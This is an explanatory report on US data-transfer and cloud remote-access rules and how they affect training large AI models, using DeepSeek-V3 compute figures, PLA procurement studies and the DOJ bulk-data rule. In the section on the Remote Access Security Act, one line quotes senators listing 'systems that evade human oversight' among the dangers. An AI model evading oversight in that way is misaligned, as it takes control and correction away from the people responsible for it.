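# Limits on Cross-Border Data Transfer and Foreign Cloud Access, and Their Effect on Training Large AI Models

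## What does training a large AI model take, and where do borders matter?

Governments control who may use a country's data and computing technology partly by limiting cross-border data transfers and foreign cloud access. Data-transfer restrictions forbid, or set conditions on, sending data abroad or giving certain foreigners access to it. Related rules on data localisation require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Limits on cloud access are newer and cover the remote use of chips in a data centre, usually rented from a cloud provider. The European Union, China and the United States all restrict some data transfers, and since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

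Both kinds of rule affect AI because a developer needs data and computing power to build a model. How much a rule can achieve depends on how much of each the developer needs and how easily each crosses a border. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because the company published the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the hours its chips ran. The company has since released a successor with more than twice as many parameters, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

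### From text to a working model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model. The model predicts each token, the training program measures the error (the "loss"), and after every batch the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers can use ordinary web pages, books and computer code because nobody has to label the data.

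The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Later training, called post-training, fixes that with far less data, chosen more carefully. DeepSeek first used supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on curated examples of good answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

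The material for this stage can also come from another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 acquired part of its reasoning ability from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which the company had built for long chains of reasoning.

Later training can matter more than its size suggests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article on three successive Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison is loose because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test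 set-ups. Still, a rule that covered only pretraining would miss a good part of what makes a model capable.

Running a model after training, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its parameters. It still takes chips, though, and serving the public takes many of them. DeepSeek's smallest unit for serving DeepSeek-V3 used 32 chips to process users' prompts and another 320 to generate the replies.

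### Six operations per parameter per token

Engineers measure compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP): single additions or multiplications. For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the model, in what is called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program then works backwards to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which adds four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and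 colleagues, 2020) derived the estimate, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same count. The count leaves out the "attention" step, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another and typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in the models of that time.

DeepSeek-V3 needs one adjustment. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one block that all tokens share. So the model has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any given token, and only those do any arithmetic. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text the formula gives

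6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many. This error matters wherever a law sets a threshold in operations.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and reports 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, in a little under two months; a single H800 would have needed about 300 years. Lengthening the passages that the model could handle took 119,000 chip-hours, and later training took only 5,000. Dividing the number of operations by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is well within what the hardware can do, so the chip records are consistent with the operation count.

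DeepSeek's whole training run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, according to the company's own report. It also excludes the cost of owning a cluster, so it isn't the price of the model, though people often quoted it that way.

The compute estimate for later stages of training has more terms. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts six operations per parameter for each token the model trains on and two for each token the model generates during training. For distillation, the paper adds two operations per parameter of the "teacher" model for each token the teacher scores. Reinforcement learning generates many tokens, so part of its computation resembles that of ordinary use.

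Ordinary use of a model requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 74 billion operations per token. Once the model has processed about 44 trillion tokens of users' prompts and its replies, running it has taken as many operations as pretraining did. A chip shortage therefore limits a country's companies both when they build models and when they offer them to customers.

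Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points to a later clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. 10^26 operations is about thirty times what DeepSeek-V3 took. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, at the speed they reached in 2024, a run of that size would last four and a half years, and finishing in two months would take roughly 60,000 of the same chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a follow-up paper on the company's hardware, mentions that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta had built clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

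None of these totals is fixed for a given level of ability, because training methods keep getting more efficient. Even with the same methods, a shortage of compute worsens results only gradually. In the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew, and a developer with a tenth of the compute who used it optimally would have ended with a loss about 12 per cent higher. Increasing the other inputs while holding one back brought diminishing returns: a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Later research shifted that ratio towards more data, but data and compute are still partial substitutes, so a rule that restricts one makes the other more valuable.

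### Sixty terabytes of text

DeepSeek-V3's training text, at 14.8 trillion tokens, takes up about 60 terabytes. The dataset of Kaplan and colleagues packed 96 gigabytes of text into 22.9 billion tokens, or 4.2 bytes per token, and at that rate DeepSeek-V3's text comes to 62 terabytes. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a collection of computer code that works out at about 3.5 bytes per token, which would make it 52 terabytes. The exact figure varies with the languages and with how the developer cuts text into tokens, but not by enough to change the order of magnitude. The text fits on a few large hard drives, and a line that carries ten gigabits per second can move it in about 13 hours.

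Much of the text is also public. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) presents a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used. The text comes from 96 snapshots of the web taken by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. Anyone may download the collection, which had grown past 18.5 trillion tokens by September 2026. DeepSeek's own corpus was mostly English and Chinese, with extra mathematics and code. To keep English web text out of a Chinese training run, a government would have to take it off the open web.

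The finished model is smaller still. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth the size of its training text. DeepSeek has put the files online for anyone to copy.

Other kinds of data are much bulkier. At five megabits per second, 60 terabytes holds about 27,000 hours of high-definition video, or three years of footage from a single camera, which is very little for training a video model. Sequencing one human genome produces roughly 100 gigabytes of raw data, so the same drives would hold data from about 600 people, while a large medical study might include 100,000. A test car whose cameras and laser scanners recorded one gigabyte per second would fill the drives in 17 hours.

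This material differs from web text in more than size. Hospitals, carmakers and laboratories hold it privately, often in the one country where they collected it, and no public archive offers a substitute. Data-transfer restrictions can therefore limit access to it much more than to web text. Such data may also become more important for general models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a newer DeepSeek model trained on a "more diverse and multimodal corpus", which includes other media as well as text.

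Chips, by contrast, are physical goods, and a training run needs thousands of them side by side. DeepSeek spread the specialised blocks of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so almost every token moved between servers dozens of times on its way through the model. The company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle that traffic. Such a cluster is hard to move abroad because it needs very fast links between its machines, a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

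The person using the cluster, however, can be anywhere. Remote access is practical because sixty terabytes of data go in, less than one comes out, and an ordinary network connection can carry the instructions in between.

### Where a border can intervene

A government can intervene when data leaves its territory, when chips enter another country, or when people in one country use chips located in another. It could also try to stop finished models from crossing borders, as the United States briefly planned to do. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control on certain model parameters, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 regulation removed that control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

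For a long time American chip controls concentrated on shipment. That left a gap, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives as its reason for acting on remote access. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (The announcement speaks of "super intelligence", the phrase that US government documents now use for AI.)

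Anyone writing a rule to limit cross-border data transfer or foreign cloud access has to decide which fact will trigger it. Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia to train a medical model on scans from a German hospital.

- A rule based on where the data lies applies at the German end. European law sets conditions for sending patients' data out of the Union, whoever owns the chips at the other end and however few of them there are.
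- A rule based on where the chip stands looks at Malaysia. If exporters may ship the chips there, the rule has done its work, and it has no bearing on who rents them afterwards.
- A rule based on headquarters looks at Shanghai. It follows the company to Malaysia or to any other country, and a subsidiary with a Singaporean address doesn't change the answer if the ultimate parent is Chinese.

US law can require a licence for a chip because of its destination or because of where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS (2026) distinguished these two requirements in guidance from May 2026, and the law firm Baker McKenzie traces the second back to November 2023. A chip bound for a Chinese company's data centre outside China therefore needs a licence even when the same chip, sent to a local company in the same country, would not.

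A data centre's location is the easiest fact to check, but it doesn't show which customer is using the computing power. A test based on the customer's headquarters covers this, provided that the cloud provider knows who really owns its customer, but it misses a person in Beijing who logs in for a firm based elsewhere. A US rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) is meant to address both gaps. It requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

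Regulators face a similar choice with data, because a foreigner can see data without moving it. For example, an engineer abroad can open a file on a server in Virginia even if the only copy stays on that server. The US rule on Americans' data therefore covers who gains access to the data as well as where it goes.

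## Why do governments say that a rival's access to data and compute is dangerous?

Governments limit data transfers for several reasons, including privacy, but the newest American rules are based on the adversary-AI argument. According to this argument, a government must keep data or compute from a rival state because the rival would use it to build or run AI that threatens others. American officials apply the argument mainly to China. Its premises differ somewhat between data and compute.

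For data, the argument runs:

1. A rival state can obtain sensitive data about another country's people through ordinary commerce.
2. The data improves the rival's AI, or gives the AI it already has something to exploit.
3. The rival uses the result for espionage, coercion or attack.
4. Withholding the data prevents enough of this to be worth the cost.

For compute, it runs:

1. A rival's companies can rent advanced chips that they may not buy.
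2. Renting lets them train or run better models than they otherwise could.
3. Those models do serious harm, chiefly by reaching the rival's armed forces and intelligence services.
4. Licensing rules can keep the chips from them at an acceptable cost.

A government doesn't need certainty on every point, since even a modest chance of grave harm can justify a rule. But each premise has to hold to some degree. If the rival can easily get the same data or compute elsewhere, for example, the rule has drawbacks and no benefit.

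### Training on Americans' data, and exploiting it

The argument that AI makes a rival's access to data dangerous combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training on data about Americans produces better models, and the second is that existing AI lets a rival use such data for blackmail, espionage or targeting.

Suppose a broker sells a file of phone locations without names. One phone is at a certain house every night and at a missile base on weekdays. A property register gives the name of the house's owner, and financial records show that he is behind on his debts. An analyst could always have done this for one person, but software can do it for everyone in the file. The rival doesn't have to train a model on the data, and a few thousand records are enough if they are the right ones, whereas one more file makes little difference to a developer training a general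 model.

In *Executive Order 14117* (2024), President Biden warned that countries of concern could use AI to analyse bulk personal data for espionage, influence campaigns, cyber operations or physical attacks. For example, they could match unrelated datasets to find people whose links to the federal government no single dataset would reveal. He also warned that bulk data could "fuel the creation and refinement of AI", and that the improved AI could then get more out of the data. Biden therefore feared a model that is good at exploiting personal records, which need not compete with the best general models.

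According to the order, a rival could buy the data from brokers or get it through suppliers, employees and investments. The rival's laws might also require companies to hand over data they hold.

The Justice Department wrote the rule that carries out the order. In its fact sheet, the department itself claims that countries of concern exploit Americans' data for cyber-attacks, blackmail, espionage and the intimidation of activists and journalists, and to strengthen their armed forces, and that AI makes them better at this. For the claim about training AI, it quotes reports from outside the department. A House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party concluded in 2023 that the party wanted to collect data on Americans "to advance its AI goals". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wrote in 2024 that China understood the value of data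 to AI and had made good data more available to its developers. That statement concerns China's data supply in general and gives no reason to think that American records would add much.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (August 2026) traces Chinese policy back to 2020, when Beijing formally classed data as a factor of production. The commission says Beijing now uses data to raise productivity, advance its AI goals and improve its intelligence collection and military capabilities, but it does not estimate how much any of these uses depends on foreign data.

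The Justice Department's rule fits the exploitation claim much better. For most purposes, it covers location data once it comes from more than 1,000 devices, and genomes once they come from more than 100 people. Location data from a thousand phones would add almost nothing to a large model's training, but it could reveal a regiment's routine. The rule also leaves out lawfully public data and data that doesn't concern individuals, which together make up most of what large language models learn from.

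### Security and the race as motives for limiting compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the official case on compute in the preamble to its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS wants to make it harder for companies headquartered in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, because it is concerned that such models could support military and intelligence work. This applies to running models as well as training them. The harms BIS lists are more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

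The rule, however, applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, whether or not they have military ties. A Shanghai company training a medical model needs the same permission as a missile designer. The link between this criterion and the harms on the list is the assumption that military or intelligence agencies will end up using commercial models. BIS makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show. In its view, these systems don't pose the same threat.

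Members of Congress who want explicit legal authority over cloud access add another motive, which is to stay ahead. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the Senate in December 2025. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives three examples of dangerous use:

- surveillance that undermines human rights;
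- training models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber-attacks or "systems that evade human oversight";
- access to tools for offensive cyber operations.

Wyden also called it key to American AI leadership and economic competitiveness to keep the best chips from unfriendly governments.

The House debated its version on 12 January 2026, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Baumgartner of Washington repeated the three examples. Representative Huizenga of Michigan asked whether Americans wanted their adversaries to dominate them "militarily and economically". He summed up the bill as saying that a company shouldn't be able to rent what it can't buy. The House text contains none of the three examples. It leaves the Secretary of Commerce to determine when remote use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security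 or foreign policy.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which the Justice Department had quoted, welcomed the rule that BIS issued in November. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar predicted that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of American chip controls since 2022 broadly, as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier models with military and civilian uses.

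The two motives lead to different rules. Exempting shopping recommendations makes sense if the aim is to prevent weapons and cyber-attacks, but not if it is to hold back a competitor's economy, because the exemption leaves a large business unrestricted. A security rule succeeds if it makes some dangerous activity harder, whereas someone defending a lead would see almost any Chinese progress as a loss, including progress in medicine.

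### What the Chinese military buys

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research and advocacy group, took the most sweeping position on how often commercial models reach the Chinese military. In a public comment, FDD (2025) predicted that "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of joining the civilian and defence sectors, would ensure that "any private-sector innovation" is rapidly weaponised. Procurement records can be used to check part of this prediction.

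For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keywords and a language model, and checked a subset of the results by hand. The notices listed 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

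Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But among contracts with a published value, state-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

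Private companies supply the PLA with AI, but it is less clear that they supply models that need thousands of advanced chips. The study counts drones, robots, logistics systems and virtual reality as AI-related. The most successful private vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. The average contract with a private vendor was worth about $170,000. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would rent about 85,000 chip-hours, or 3 per cent of what DeepSeek-V3 took, which is too little to train a large model from scratch. The PLA is more likely buying tools that companies adapted from existing products, and a commercial model would reach it the same way.

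The data contains no classified contracts and is missing a set of notices from early 2023. The researchers classified companies using self-reported information, and they think many of the private vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. They can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern. The data supports the claim that many private firms sell to the PLA, which is much weaker than FDD's claim about "any" firm.

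For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA described what it wanted to buy. In some, the PLA asked suppliers to deploy language models trained on American hardware, including DeepSeek's models. It also sought advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and software to detect ships and submarines, generate deepfakes and support commanders' decisions. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

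A request shows what an army wants, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the resulting systems worked or entered service. Many requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away, which suggests that they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They didn't count requests by technique or task, and the documents are no longer online, so an outsider can't find out how many concerned DeepSeek.

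They nonetheless conclude that looser export controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and deploy such systems. This is plausible for future models, but DeepSeek has already published the files for its existing ones, and rules on renting chips cannot withdraw them. How much future models would help depends heavily on the task. A commander's planning assistant may improve with every new generation of language model, while a sonar classifier may hardly change.

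Most of the private vendors and research institutions in the award data are not under American sanctions, so a list of named companies would miss them. This is an argument for a rule based on where an organisation is headquartered. Bresnick was more pessimistic, and in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that CSET quotes, he took the wide range of technologies as a sign of America's "limited ability" to constrain China's military modernisation at all.

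### Does more data make an army stronger?

The training claim is part of an older debate about whether China has a "data advantage". Matt Pottinger and David Feith made the case for alarm in an essay published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). They called data the oil of the 21st century, the resource that would fuel AI algorithms, economic strength and national power, and they thought China was winning.

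CSET's *Messier than Oil* disputes the comparison between data and oil. Unlike oil, which is much the same wherever it comes from, data describes something in particular, so the total amount a country produces is a poor measure of its advantage in any one application. According to CSET, the advantage goes to whichever country first has data for a specific task stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train an algorithm. Commercial data would seldom qualify for military operations, because these depend on their own environments and commercial data and models are hard to transfer to them. A study by the think tank MacroPolo, described in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, broke the value of data into five elements and found China ahead on some and the United States on others.

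The PLA's requests partly support this. The PLA wants sonar recordings, salinity measurements, and satellite readings of sea height and temperature to help it find submarines, a task for which Americans' shopping and medical records would be no use.

CSET's point about transfer is less convincing today because it describes models that learn one task from labelled examples. Developers now adapt one general model to many tasks, and the PLA's interest in DeepSeek is an attempt to do so for military tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. It also argues that widely available commercial models can spread those abilities and that no reliable method prevents this. This is a good reply to CSET, but it supports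 the claim that a rival's access to compute is dangerous more than the same claim about data. The army gets a model that learned mostly from public text, and no restriction on personal data would have stopped its training.

Foreign data could still be worth more to China than its volume suggests. Ryseff (2020), in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, pointed out that Chinese datasets contain little about conditions outside China. He also considered commercial personal data valuable for intelligence work, which repeats the exploitation claim. Procurement records give that claim some support, since the PLA has asked for systems that combine location information from news reports, commercial vendors and governments to follow events at home and abroad. These requests are evidence of demand for such data, but not of any particular harm to Americans.

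Useful data alone does not give a country a military advantage. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) defines "analytic superiority" in war as the ability to collect and process data, build powerful models from it and deploy them in military systems. An army that is bad at deployment will gain little from a larger dataset. On present evidence, the exploitation claim is the sounder basis for restricting Americans' data, while the training claim is mostly conjecture outside fields such as genomics, where the data is scarce and private.

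### Keeping a rival dependent

Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips, has long disputed that the benefits of denying them to China outweigh the harms. It argues that Chinese developers who can't get American chips will buy Chinese ones, which funds better Chinese chips and leads the developers' engineers to write software for those chips. If the developers keep using American products, the United States keeps the revenue and some leverage. Nvidia has a financial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

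The US government accepts part of the reasoning. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), President Trump ordered a single federal strategy to promote exports of American AI technology and standards, with support for partner countries that adopt them. China isn't a partner in that sense, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which suggests that the government does not believe in denying China all access to advanced chips.

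A supplier gains leverage from a customer's dependence only if it is willing to cut the customer off and the customer can't replace the product before the cutoff. Meanwhile, the customer can use the product, and requests for Nvidia and AMD chips by China's People's Liberation Army suggest that the Chinese military may be one of the customers.

A cloud provider can see who its customer is and close the account at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip that has reached Shanghai. Anyone who wants to keep a rival dependent on their technology should therefore prefer renting out compute to selling chips. However, the customer keeps any model it has finished training, even after the account is closed.

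Supporters of denying access sometimes offer poor evidence too. In the House debate, Representative Amo of Rhode Island argued that the controls on China and Russia must have been working because both countries had tried so hard to get around them. Evasion shows that they value American chips more than the alternatives, but not how many chips get through or how much the shortage slows anyone down. Answering those questions takes evidence on the Chinese developers themselves.

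### The rival as a reason for fewer rules at home

Some also argue for deregulation on the grounds that if a country limits its own AI developers and China doesn't limit its own, China will take the lead and do the harm the limits were supposed to prevent. President Trump connected leadership with deregulation in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, January 2025).

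A government can consistently want to slow a rival and speed up its own companies, but the arguments for the two can conflict. Export controls are supposed to create or preserve a lead, and a country with a comfortable lead can adopt some safety rules at home without losing it. An official who warns that even light domestic regulation would forfeit the lead is admitting that the controls haven't gained the country much time. The argument also depends on how many weeks or months a particular rule would delay the developers it binds, which its supporters rarely specify.

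Concern about a rival's access to data can also become an argument against privacy law. Ryseff reported a belief among Chinese AI experts that a large population and lax privacy controls gave their country a durable advantage. If so, strict privacy law is a handicap. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, rejected the idea in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, arguing that data is not "a general-purpose resource". If Matheny is right, governments have less reason to fear that exported data will train a dangerous model, and less reason to weaken privacy at home to compete.

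### What evidence would test the premises

The easiest point to check is whether a rival can buy data and rent compute commercially. Investigators can try to buy sensitive data through a front company and record which brokers ask questions. Cloud providers' customer records would show how much computing capacity companies with Chinese parents rent, and where.

A developer could test the training claim by training the same model with and without a set of American health or location records, then comparing the results on a task that matters to an intelligence service. A negligible difference would count heavily against the claim. Testing the exploitation claim requires case histories in which counter-intelligence officers trace a blackmail attempt or a recruitment back to purchased data. For compute, it would be useful to compare models that a Chinese company trained on rented chips abroad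 with models it trained on the chips it had at home.

To test for harm, researchers would have to trace the PLA's requests through to contract awards, deliveries and use. It would help to know which model runs inside a delivered system, and whether an older or smaller one would have been good enough. The case for the rule is strong if military tools improve markedly with each new model, but if most work equally well on models that anyone can already download, limiting compute protects much less than BIS supposes.

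The remote-access rule will provide evidence on the effects of denying access. Researchers can track whether Chinese companies release weaker or later models after November 2026, switch to Chinese chips or rent computing power elsewhere, and compare this with the business that American suppliers lose. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to tell two congressional committees what risk prompted any planned rule, how the rule would address it and how it might affect the American economy. The bill allows classified briefings, so the public might never see this information.

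## What does the US rule on Americans' data prohibit?

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, a set of regulations written under Executive Order 14117, took effect on 8 April 2025 and is codified at 28 CFR Part 202. The department's *Data Security* page describes the regulations as "effectively export controls". Like export controls, they treat destinations differently, so an American company may, on certain conditions, sell a German buyer data that it may not sell a Chinese one. Whether a deal is lawful also depends on what the data is about, how many people it covers and the type of contract.

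### Who must comply, and who counts as a covered person

The rule binds "US persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The term therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in California but not an American company's subsidiary in Shanghai.

The rule limits their dealings with six countries of concern (China with Hong Kong and Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and with "covered persons" tied to those countries. According to the Justice Department fact sheet, covered persons are:

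- foreign companies registered or mainly based in a country of concern, or at least half owned by one;
- foreign companies in which covered persons own at least half;
- foreigners who work for a country of concern or for a covered company;
- foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern.

The department can also add people and companies by name, wherever they are.

Citizenship alone doesn't make anyone a covered person. In the preamble to the rule, the Department of Justice (2025) explained that a Chinese citizen who lives and works in the United States is a US person. A Chinese citizen living in Singapore isn't a covered person either, unless his employer is a covered person or the department has named him as one. An AI company with offices in San Francisco, Singapore and Beijing therefore has to control which files the Beijing office can open, but it generally doesn't have to restrict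 what Chinese citizens in its other offices can see.

The department refused to apply lighter rules to secure research platforms, where outsiders can analyse data but can't take it away, because it regards access by a covered person as equivalent to export.

The rule does not cover purely domestic deals. A Chinese company's Californian subsidiary can buy health records from an American hospital and train a model on them in California, unless the department has named the subsidiary as a covered person. The rule applies when the subsidiary gives its parent access to the records.

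### Six kinds of data

The rule applies to six kinds of sensitive personal data. One of them, human 'omic data, includes genomic data as well as large-scale measurements of a person's proteins, RNA and gene regulation.

| Kind of data | Applies above | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human 'omic data: genomic | 100 people | All or part of a person's genetic code |
| Human 'omic data: other | 1,000 people | Surveys of the proteins in a tissue |
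| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Face images, voice prints or gait in a recognition system |
| Precise geolocation | 1,000 devices | Positions accurate to within 1,000 metres |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people | Diagnoses, test results, exercise logs |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | Card purchases, debts, credit reports |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people | An advertising ID together with an IP address |

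The rule covers identifiers only in certain combinations. A list of IP addresses alone isn't covered. Neither is a list of names with postal addresses, because the rule excludes contact details linked only to other contact details. When a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies to the whole dataset.

A company has to add up everything it has provided to the same recipient over the previous 12 months, but not what other companies have provided. In arguing against raising the thresholds, the Department of Justice noted that if 50 Americans each gave one covered person the genomes of 99 people, the recipient would have nearly 5,000. The present thresholds already allow this, as long as the sellers aren't acting together to evade the rule. The thresholds are rough because the department distinguished only between orders of magnitude. It twice asked commenters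 for evidence favouring one figure over another, but received none it could use.

The rule sets no minimum amount for "government-related data", which covers locations inside sites on a published list and any sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent federal employees, contractors or soldiers. Data about soldiers can fall outside this definition if the seller doesn't market it that way. The preamble cites a *WIRED* investigation that used data from an American broker to find up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. A file with only those devices would be well under the threshold, and the military sites that the department added to its list in the final rule are all in the United States and its territories. A broker who didn't advertise the phones as soldiers' phones could probably sell that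 file without breaking the rule.

Anonymised, pseudonymised and encrypted data all count towards the thresholds, partly because buyers can often identify people by combining datasets. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, recalls a *New York Times* investigation of 50 billion supposedly anonymous location signals, in which reporters followed a Secret Service agent closely enough to reconstruct the president's movements. The department's other reason is that some data is dangerous even without names, such as a map of where people gather on a base. AI developers routinely strip names from training data, and a model can learn just as well from a scan without one. Under many privacy laws, removing names would free the data for use, but it doesn't exempt the data from this rule.

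### Prohibited and restricted deals

The rule applies only to commercial deals, in which someone pays or gives something else of value. It prohibits data brokerage with covered persons outright. Data brokerage includes any sale or licence of data to a recipient who didn't collect it directly from the people concerned. A fitness app that sells its own users' records is therefore engaging in data brokerage, even if it makes most of its money from subscriptions.

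The rule also prohibits any commercial deal that gives a covered person access to bulk 'omic data, or to blood and tissue samples from which someone could derive it. It exempts samples that the recipient will use only to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A limited study by the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which the department consulted, suggests that the rule would affect few research projects. Its review of clinical trials found only one active American trial that had more than 100 participants, gathered 'omic data and had a site in China.

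Vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means that a company may make them if it meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The company must control access to its systems and mask, encrypt or otherwise protect the data, so that covered persons can't access anything they could link to individuals or decrypt with commonly available technology. Encryption alone isn't enough, because a vendor who also holds the key can read the data. The company must also carry out due diligence, keep records and commission audits. An American company can therefore appoint a director who lives in Beijing, as long as he can't open the sensitive files.

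In one of the rule's examples, a financial company hires a data scientist who is a covered person and gives him administrator rights over customers' financial records. A commenter asked whether the rule's exemption for ordinary financial services would apply if the data scientist were building an AI assistant as part of those services. The department said it would not, because giving a covered person such data to develop an AI product isn't a normal part of providing financial services.

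Sales to other foreigners are lawful, but the contract must bar the buyer from passing the data on to covered persons in a later deal. The American seller must also report known or suspected violations. Liability depends on what a company knew or reasonably should have known. A cloud provider generally isn't responsible when a customer uses its servers for a prohibited deal.

The rule exempts many data transfers, including those for federal government business, research under federal grants, routine payroll and administration within a corporate group, and telecommunications, as well as many connected with drug approvals and clinical trials.

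### When licensing a model becomes a data transfer

A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so a software licence can amount to an illegal data transfer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) gives an example in section 202.301(b)(1).

Suppose the American subsidiary of a company headquartered in a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk sensitive data about Americans, including health records. Disclosing that data isn't the chatbot's main purpose, but users can get it to reproduce the health records by asking the right questions. The subsidiary knows or should know this, and it sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. Selling a subscription to the parent is therefore data brokerage, even if the licence doesn't refer to the training data.

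The subsidiary broke the rule by giving covered persons a chatbot that it knew or should have known could disclose the records. Training the chatbot was not a violation, and the same subscription would be lawful if the chatbot couldn't disclose the records.

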